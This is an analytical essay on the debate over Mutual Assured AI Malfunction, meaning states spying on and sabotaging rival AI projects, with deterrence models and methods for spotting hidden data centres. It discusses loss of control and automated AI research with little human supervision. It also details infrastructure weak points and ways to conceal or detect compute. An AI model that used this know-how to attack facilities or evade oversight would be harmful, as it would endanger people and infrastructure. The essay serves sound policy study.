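# Whether State Spying on and Sabotage of Rival AI Projects Serves AI Safety

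## What state operations against AI projects are, and who proposes them

State operations against AI projects are actions by which a government spies on, disrupts or destroys another party's work on advanced AI. The target may be a foreign company, a government laboratory, or the chips, buildings and power supply they need. Governments have long spied on one another's industries, but the idea that such operations could make the world safer is newer. On this view, a state with enough offensive capability, meaning the means to carry out these operations by cyber or physical attack, could halt a reckless AI project or discourage anyone from starting one.

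The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's commercial products. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the literature also uses a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that performs at about human level across a wide variety of tasks. Researchers fear loss of control, in which such a system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Governments also fear that a rival will keep control of the system and use it against them.

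### How developers make a model, and why an attacker can reach it

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. The developer passes text, images and other data through it, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve later outputs. This computation, called the training run, takes weeks or months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together in a data centre, a building or campus with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The run produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training.

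The effect of an attack depends on its timing. Before a training run, a state can delay the supply of chips or power equipment. During the run, it can interrupt or corrupt the computation. After the run, the developer can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre then wrecks expensive hardware but leaves the model intact.

Frontier AI depends on a small number of sites, firms and people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists four reasons why governments could control AI through its chips: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. The list is meant for regulators, but the same facts help an attacker choose targets. Skilled people are also scarce. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists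 on whom progress depends in the hundreds.

Hiding a large AI project is hard. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and data centre executives. All of them agreed that a national superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal from adversaries. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the work over several states would not solve the problem, because the communication links between the campuses would be too vulnerable.

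This exposure may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, expects better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training to eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier. It adds that a leading project might use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software that even a well-resourced state could not easily break in. Its disagreement with the Gladstone interviewees over distributed training is partly about timing, since they were describing a cluster that the United States might begin building in 2025.

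### Four kinds of operation

People in this debate often say "sabotage" or "cyber operations" for activities with very different effects. Four of them need separate names.

**Intelligence collection** means watching a project or copying its secrets without altering anything. It covers satellite pictures, human sources and intrusions into company networks. Harris and Harris judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and they quote a researcher who said people at one of them joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Taking a rival's model weights affects safety differently from learning how far the rival has got, because it leaves two holders of a possibly dangerous system where there was one.

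**Covert degradation** means harming a project quietly, so that its staff blame bad luck or bad engineering. The broad categories are corrupting software or data, tampering with components and obstructing supplies. Harris and Harris give a hypothetical example of obstructed supplies. American data centres depend on Chinese-made generators and transformers, and if Beijing began diverting these to its own sites, American buyers would see only longer delivery times and blame ordinary shortages.

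**Overt cyberattack** also works through computer networks, but the victim knows it has been attacked, even if nobody admits to it. Halting a training run or shutting down a data centre does damage and also sends a message.

A **physical strike** uses missiles, drones, bombs or saboteurs on the ground. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it, so the strikes show that a state will hit data centres in wartime but are no evidence that one would do so in peacetime to stop a training run.

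The largest step in severity is between the last two. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks the possible actions from cyberattacks, through unattributed sabotage, assassinations and conventional missile strikes, up to nuclear detonations. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules. An argument that supports cyberattacks therefore does not automatically support missile strikes.

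US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, fall outside all four categories. They also slow a rival's AI work, but they do it by blocking sales, not by entering or damaging anyone's systems.

### Deterring a project and preventing it

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to result from it. Strategists distinguish two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. A government that expects its training run to end in corrupted weights, for example, has little reason to pay for it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, so a government might expect the run to succeed but still hold back for fear of sanctions or military retaliation.

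The best-known sabotage proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It borrows its vocabulary from nuclear deterrence, which rested on punishment because neither superpower could stop the other's missiles but each could retaliate. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, since retaliatory strikes are not the core of the threat, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out.

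Prevention means making the project fail or run late, and it does not depend on what the project's leaders expect. In international relations, a preventive attack is one made against a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming stronger later. Most proposals to disable a foreign AI project fit that description.

A state that wants to deter a rival has to reveal something of what it can do, because a threat deters only people who know about it. Preventing the rival's progress through a covert operation instead requires secrecy, because a defender who learns how the intruder got in can block that route. A state might therefore delay a rival's project for a year without deterring anyone, if the rival's engineers never find out why their training runs keep failing.

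### The case in five steps

Advocates differ over details, but the claim that offensive capabilities serve AI safety needs roughly these steps:

1. Some AI projects endanger everyone, including people in countries that have no part in them.
2. A state can see which projects these are, early enough to act.
3. It can stop them, or slow them by a useful amount.
4. The threat of its doing so changes what developers and governments choose to do.
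5. The costs, among them the risk of war, are smaller than the danger.

The following sections test each link. The third and fourth can partly substitute for each other. If sabotage reliably works, it can protect people even from a government that threats would not deter. If the threat of sabotage reliably works, nobody has to carry it out, and a rival's belief in the capability may matter more than the capability itself. The other three links have no substitute. For example, skill at sabotage does not improve safety if a state cannot tell a reckless project from a careful one.

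If a chain of this kind has five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all five hold only about a third of the time. Delaney does a similar calculation for MAIM, with China as the saboteur and the United States in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China will then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are one analyst's judgements, useful mainly for showing where a sceptic and a believer would have to disagree.

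With his 25 per cent figure, Delaney estimates whether sabotage will hold back a race to superintelligence. He treats whether anyone should want it to as a separate question, so two people who accept his figure could still want opposite policies. The answer to that second question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) with or without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominates.

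### Two motives for the same operation

The first step in the chain is ambiguous, because a project can look dangerous for two reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the MAIM proposal, says that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control. The newsletter concludes that rivals would have grounds for sabotage either way. That is a reasonable prediction about frightened governments, but as an argument about safety it combines two aims that can conflict.

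A state may act against an AI project for safety, to stop reckless development by anyone, or out of rivalry, to stop a rival from succeeding even if the rival is careful. A well-run Chinese project would reassure an American official who acted purely for safety. An official who acted out of rivalry would consider it the worst case, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is more useful as a weapon than one that does not.

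Suppose an American operation sets a Chinese training run back by six months. The operation serves safety if American developers spend those months learning how to control their own systems. If they continue at full speed instead, it lengthens the American lead and leaves the risk that somebody builds an uncontrollable system about the same. The intrusion and the damage are identical in both cases, and China would probably react the same way.

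Harris and Harris argue for this sort of delay, for both reasons. Their plan begins with actively slowing China's progress towards superintelligence. They reason that nobody knows how hard such a system will be to control, so the United States must extend its lead "by any means necessary" to gain time to develop the tools of control. They also describe a superintelligence under American control as a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They concede that delaying an adversary risks escalation, but answer that building what amounts to a superweapon does too.

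One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would make the state stop. A government acting for safety would hold its own laboratories to the same standard as the foreign project and call off the operation once that project met it. The Gladstone plan passes part of this test. It says better intelligence on China could give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all if control looked unlikely. The plan does less well on calling off the operation, because it describes no standard of care that would earn a Chinese project relief from sabotage. It also reports that no national security professional consulted for it took cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

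There is some reason to expect rivalry to dominate in practice. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which the race for AGI might tempt a state into preventive war. They judge such a war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the state most tempted to attack would be the leader protecting its position, and its attack would be hard to describe as restraint on a reckless project. Their paper is about war, though, and spying and sabotage may follow a different pattern.

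### Who proposed what, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large training runs, which states would enforce by airstrike on a data centre if necessary.
- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an essay that superintelligence might arrive before 2030 and that the US government would end up taking charge of its development.
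- **November 2024:** The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.
- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the MAIM proposal with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.
- **April 2025:** Harris and Harris urged the United States to delay China's progress actively, whether or not it set up a national project of its own.
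- **May 2025:** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treated "Threat of Sabotage" as one possible future for the world, and noted that it would require states to have high visibility into one another's AI infrastructure.
- **September 2025:** Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the MAIM proposal and defended it against its critics.
- **December 2025:** CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a debate that ran from a "Manhattan Project" to military preemption, and advised humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.
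- **August 2026:** CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommended that Washington rehearse, in a simulated crisis, whether and by what means it would step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and that it prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" the technology if China got there first.
- **September 2026:** Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented that report as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centres, although the think tank's own summary does not mention strikes.

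Critics have also proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that the United States and China should rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

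## The argument that threats of sabotage deter dangerous AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the most developed case that threats of sabotage can restrain AI projects. It argues that a government has little reason to bid for AI dominance if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

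### From fear of a rival to restraint

The argument starts from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence, whether or not it can control it. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival that did control it could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than everyone else, and this worries them more than any single weapon. Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) discuss two examples in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*: AI that helps to find nuclear submarines, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Either could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since American ones, for instance, would not reassure Russia.

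Advocates of MAIM expect that a state with a small lead would get that far ahead through intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research autonomously and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that acquires 100,000 AI researchers, all world class and working at a hundred times human speed. A head start of a few months could then decide the outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja also think recursion increases the risk of losing control of AI, because humans would supervise very little of the work.

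Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that so large a gap will open. From 2022 to 2025 the United States led China by only about six months, and capabilities advanced at a manageable pace. China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to, and states could harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a deterrent without leading in AI. A commenter defending MAIM replied that a short gap in time becomes a large gap in capability once recursive self-improvement speeds up AI progress. The commenter also counted theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap, though it does nothing to prevent a loss of control.

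The next claim is that frightened states will act. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals even when little is at stake. This is good evidence that governments will have the tools, but weaker evidence that leaders will use them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They would expect states to be more willing to risk war if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba rather than accept a strategic disadvantage. If they are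 right, threats of sabotage will be most believable when there is the least time left to carry them out.

The argument also depends on AI projects being fragile. They rely on a few large sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centres run too hot to bury easily, that security at most companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. It is harder to establish how much delay an attack would cause, but for deterrence it is enough that a project's leaders expect serious damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say these leaders must assume that "competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

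According to this argument, states will therefore hold back. Hendrycks expects them to give up only the attempt to get superintelligence first, and to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. He and Khoja hope this restraint will last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### The ladder and the measures to keep it stable

A state that sees a threatening project is supposed to start with small measures and work up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five rungs:

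1. Espionage, to learn how far the rival has got and what a saboteur could disrupt.
2. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers.
3. Overt cyberattack on the data centre or on the power and cooling that it needs.
4. Physical attack on the data centre.
5. Broader hostilities, in which the state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating in this order gives the rival repeated chances to back down. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, gives a second reason in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025): a state that does not know how well the milder measures work has to try them before it can tell whether it needs the harsher ones. Hendrycks considers physical strikes "pretty needless", because a saboteur could disable the power plant next door. Unlike the other four rungs, broader hostilities threaten harm beyond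 the project, which turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the arrangement to remain stable on its own, so they propose several measures for governments. The first is to make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. The second is to build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks takes this idea from nuclear strategy, where "city avoidance" meant aiming missiles at military bases instead of populations, and he notes that an attack on a data centre's power plant does much more harm if the plant also supplies a city. The third is to accept inspections, so that rivals need not rely on spying alone. He cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed mutual inspection to promote stability.

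The remaining measure, which runs against most advice on computer security, is that states should not harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks doubts that companies could secure themselves against a superpower anyway. He thinks an American company would lose most of its workforce if it dismissed every Chinese researcher and required security clearances for the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes in its research agenda that, under such a policy, security must be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage one another. Companies would find that level hard to aim for, because a flaw that lets in a foreign military may also let in a criminal gang.

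*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects came to resist cyberattack and other quiet sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would deliberately lead to this situation, in which the United States could harden its projects, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit that this is risky, but it keeps open the option of a decisive American victory, and they are not sure that it is riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

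### Prediction and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM predicts what states will do or recommends what they should do. Much of it is prediction. Hendrycks said in an interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. An appendix to the paper states that its authors are not advocating attacks.

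Yet siting data centres remotely, allowing inspections and holding back from hardening projects against attack are all recommendations. In the same interview Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to improve its spying on foreign AI programmes and to develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them, to make the deterrent more credible. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". MAIM's proponents therefore predict that states will want to sabotage dangerous projects, and recommend that states build the means to do so and leave their own projects exposed. They do not recommend that anyone attack now.

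How much harm the recommendations could do depends on whether the forecast is right. If states are going to threaten one another's AI projects anyway, agreed escalation ladders and inspections make a bad situation safer. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this reasoning when they reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. If governments would otherwise have left one another's training runs alone, the same advice could help create the hostility it is meant to manage. Abecassis asks why, beyond export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. The lack of observed cases is weak evidence against the forecast, because covert sabotage can go unnoticed and MAIM predicts serious action only when superintelligence looks close.

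### What a working threat requires

Abecassis agrees that states will not sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence, but he thinks MAIM in its published form is unlikely to deter anyone reliably. Drawing on the literature on deterrence, he sets out seven conditions:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The other side can monitor the red line.
3. The other side can communicate the red line clearly.
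4. The other side credibly has the capability to carry out its threat.
5. The other side credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain from the action.
7. The state under threat responds to costs and benefits.

The sharpest dispute is over the red line, the point at which a rival's AI project would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It argues that permitted uses, such as AI that writes software on its own, are very close to a decisive advantage, and that recursive self-improvement might close the gap before a rival noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections recursive self-improvement takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. That process may start soon. The AI commentator Zvi (2026),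 in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

Even a slow recursion may have no clear beginning. Abecassis borrows the term "salami slicing" from disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Suppose a company hands half of its research to AI systems, then four fifths, then everything except a manager's final approval. A rival would struggle to say when research became fully automated. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of the feedback may already be visible in how AI coding agents contribute to AI engineering.

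The technology makes it even harder for a foreign government to judge a rival's AI project from outside. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model trained to program better may also become a better AI researcher, whether or not its developers wanted that. Developers cannot predict exactly how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, for example, and its abilities can grow after training as people find better tools and methods for it.

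Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Laws that demand "reasonable" behaviour also work without exact definitions. Hendrycks and Khoja do reject thresholds as vague as "AGI", and they expect talks between governments to make the line more precise over time. If talks fail, an early, limited act of sabotage can show that a state has gone too far.

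Defenders of sabotage threats are right that a threat can work without an exact trigger, but their examples are easier cases than AI research. Both sides know when a cyberattack has blacked out a region, and when a law says "reasonable", a court eventually decides what the word means. When AI research is automated gradually, no single event shows that a project has crossed the line, and no court rules on whether it has. Ambiguity restrains a leader who fears being close to the line, but it has little effect on one who sees each new step as routine.

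Governments could choose a line that is easier to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests one that a state crosses by training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe these much more easily, but enforcing such a line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out earlier lines, and they say the inspections proposed under MAIM would help states commit to them.

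Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand those inspections. MIRI calls this argument circular. For example, China might demand access to American data centres and threaten to sabotage any recursion it finds. If China cannot tell whether a recursion is under way, the United States has little to fear from refusing, so China would need the access before its threat could be effective. China could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, as a penalty for refusal. Abecassis thinks states would have reason to resist that kind of blackmail, which he considers apparently unprecedented.

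Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly address the charge of circularity, but their account suggests a reply. Deterrence starts with what each state can find out and do alone, and develops into verification later. Spying might therefore reveal enough to start this process, although a critique in AI Frontiers argues that observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A state could also threaten to act on suspicion alone. That would give an innocent rival a good reason to allow inspections, but it would also lead to more attacks on projects that were doing nothing wrong.

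### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, and find that sabotage of AI projects lacks, or may lack, most of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual and nobody has agreed on a line |
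| Each side can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, or visible but hard to interpret |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may be impossible to identify |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether the ability to respond would survive |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move |
| Weapons rarely escape their owner's control | Advanced AI might |
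| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM as a threat of retaliation. They say it threatens to stop a project, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They are right that, on this reading, MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state can halt a training run without knowing who last attacked it or admitting what it did. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption", although by the usual definition it is prevention. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

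This answers the points in two rows of the table but not the rest. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that poor visibility and uncertain results make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has survived even with some of its assumptions under strain. They also say that MAIM has to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to prevent a war for most of a century.

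A further objection is that fear of retaliation could stop a state from carrying out its threat of sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case China's threat to sabotage American projects would be empty. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of successful ambiguity supports this objection, because if fear of an American nuclear response protects the power grid from cyberattack, it may also protect a data centre that draws power from that grid.

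Secrecy would help the saboteur, since a victim that cannot identify its attacker cannot easily punish it. The difficulty of identifying attackers, which Wildeford and Delaney count as a weakness of MAIM, is an advantage in this respect. But unnoticed sabotage deters nobody, so the most covert forms of sabotage are the most believable as threats and the least useful as warnings. A missile strike would be a much clearer warning, but it is harder to believe that a state would carry one out.

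### When racing still pays

The remaining conditions concern the choice facing the state under threat. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what sabotage has to achieve. Let *d* be the chance that rivals detect a project and *q* the chance that sabotage then succeeds. *G* is the gain from finishing the project, *L* the loss if saboteurs wreck it, and *V* the value of holding back. A government that goes by expected value will race if

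(1 − *dq*)*G* − *dqL* > *V*

The chance that rivals find the project is *d*, and the chance that they stop it once they find it is *q*, so the chance that they do both is *dq*. Suppose the government gains *G* = 100 if the project succeeds, loses *L* = 20 if rivals stop it, and gets *V* = 40 if it holds back. If *d* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, then *dq* = 0.35, and racing is worth 65 − 7 = 58 on average. That is more than 40, so the government races. If *d* and *q* are both 0.9, *dq* rises to 0.81 and racing is worth only 19 − 16.2 = 2.8, so the government holds back.

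Rearranging the formula gives the point at which deterrence begins to work:

*dq* ≥ (*G* − *V*) / (*G* + *L*)

With these numbers the threshold is 60/120, or 0.5. Spying and sabotage that each succeed 70 per cent of the time fall just short of it, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The combined probability also depends on whether leaders are willing to order the sabotage. If detection and sabotage are each 90 per cent reliable but there is only a 50 per cent chance that leaders give the order, the combined probability is about 0.41, and the government races in this case too.

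The result is very sensitive to *G*. MIRI stresses that Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as global dominance and permanent security. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) likewise calls the plausible advantage from breaking an AI agreement "tremendous". Even if *d* and *q* are both 0.9, deterrence fails once *G* passes about 296, roughly three times its original value. At *G* = 10,000, the saboteur needs a combined success rate above 99.4 per cent. As *G* grows without limit, the required rate approaches 100 per cent, which no intelligence service can guarantee. Sabotage that only delays a project deters even less, because the prize remains available later.

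The saboteur could instead raise the loss, *L*. With *G* at 10,000 and both probabilities at 0.9, *L* would have to rise from 20 to about 2,300, far more than the loss from a ruined training run. The extra harm would have to come from outside the project, which is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment. Manheim openly accepts this reasoning for breaches of an AI agreement, and wants states to publicly declare that they will impose penalties larger than a defector's gains.

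The size of *G* depends on what leaders believe about loss of control. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 100 and that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing *K*. Then *G* = 85 − 0.15*K*. If *K* is 300, *G* falls to 40 and racing is no better than holding back, even without sabotage. The 15 per cent figure comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, pausing is in each state's own interest once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough. Below that level, two closely matched states both race.

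Another of their cases fits the safety argument for sabotage unusually well. In it, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it by cutting corners on safety. Such a leader would have a reason to threaten sabotage even if it cared only about safety.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In his model the race has already begun, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe strikes both sides whoever causes it. Each side therefore expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it races or holds back, so the harm cancels out of the decision, and a worse disaster does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with the intuition behind mutual assured destruction, that a large enough shared disaster will restrain both players. His result differs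 from that of Roussel and colleagues largely because a mutual pause avoids the disaster in their model, while in his the rival will deploy its system regardless.

The ability to sabotage also raises *V*, though this is not obvious from the inequality. A state that can stop its rival's project is no longer in the position that Tan describes, because it can hold back without being at the rival's mercy. With the original numbers, raising *V* from 40 to 70 lowers the threshold for *dq* from 0.5 to 0.25, so the mediocre spying and sabotage in the first example (0.35) become enough to deter.

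Threats deter less when holding back is less attractive. If holding back is as bad as having one's project wrecked, so that *V* = −*L*, the threshold rises to 1 and no threat short of certain failure deters. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who make essentially this objection, that halting a programme is about as bad as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can tie MAIM's threats to especially risky methods such as recursion, and so push a determined rival towards safer ones. A state that avoids recursion also keeps its ordinary AI industry, which puts *V* well above −*L*. Hendrycks has said that states might eventually permit superintelligence under multilateral conditions with clear sharing of the benefits. This too would make holding back more attractive, and Tan finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to deploy too early.

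Governments do not strictly maximise expected value. Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious leadership might refuse to invest heavily in a project that would probably fail, even if expected value favoured trying. He also thinks fear of a rival could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the development, so a government may simply let them continue rather than intervene and risk spoiling whatever chance it has of winning.

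## What spying on foreign AI projects can reveal

A government must find a dangerous AI project before it can threaten or sabotage it, but intelligence about rival projects is also useful to a government that plans to do neither. If American leaders knew that Chinese developers were two years behind, for example, they could allow their own developers more time for safety testing. They would want to know how capable the Chinese systems were, what China's leaders intended to do with them, and how carefully the developers were working. Capability is the easiest of these to estimate from a distance. Evidence of intent and care lies mostly in conversations, test results and internal decisions.

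| What a spy observes | Capability | Intent | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and cooling | A rough limit on the site's computing power | The scale of the ambition | Almost nothing |
| Electricity use | Whether the site is running, and how hard | Little, since the same load can serve customers or internal research | Almost nothing |
| Chip purchases | The computing power a company could assemble | A hint, if it buys far more than its products need | Almost nothing |
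| Staff | Research strengths | Which teams are growing | The size of the safety team, but not its influence |
| Internal communications | Test results and forecasts | Plans and deadlines | Whether managers act on warnings |
| Model weights | What the model can do when tested | Little | How the model behaves, but not how its developer supervises it |

### Buildings, power and chips

Commercial satellite images of large data centres show the main halls, cooling equipment, backup generators and construction progress, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Its two cases, a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, revealed mismatches between company announcements and what was visible on the ground. The chips are indoors, so analysts have to infer their number from the power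 and cooling equipment.

Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a site's size in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. One automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip threshold for recognising a site rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

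Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign spy would also have to steal the records from the power company. A project could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that some aircraft carriers have reactors of roughly that scale.

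Analysts can learn more from chip sales about who owns computing power than about where it is. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden one.

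*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places to hide a data centre. The seabed would hide a finished one well, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. A mine would be easier to work in, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

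A hidden project would probably be much smaller than the leading ones that operate openly. A one-gigawatt campus like the one Meta has announced could run about 770,000 H100s, at 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Outside observation therefore works well while dangerous AI needs the largest data centres, but becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

### What outsiders cannot see

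The main thing spying can miss is progress in algorithms. In an essay for AI Frontiers in August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued that advocates of MAIM rely too much on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and satellite images show none of them. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had not warned them adequately.

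Arnold raises three further problems:

- **Speed.** A breakthrough could come and go before a rival's intelligence agencies understood it. Leaders who suspected one would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking on what they had.
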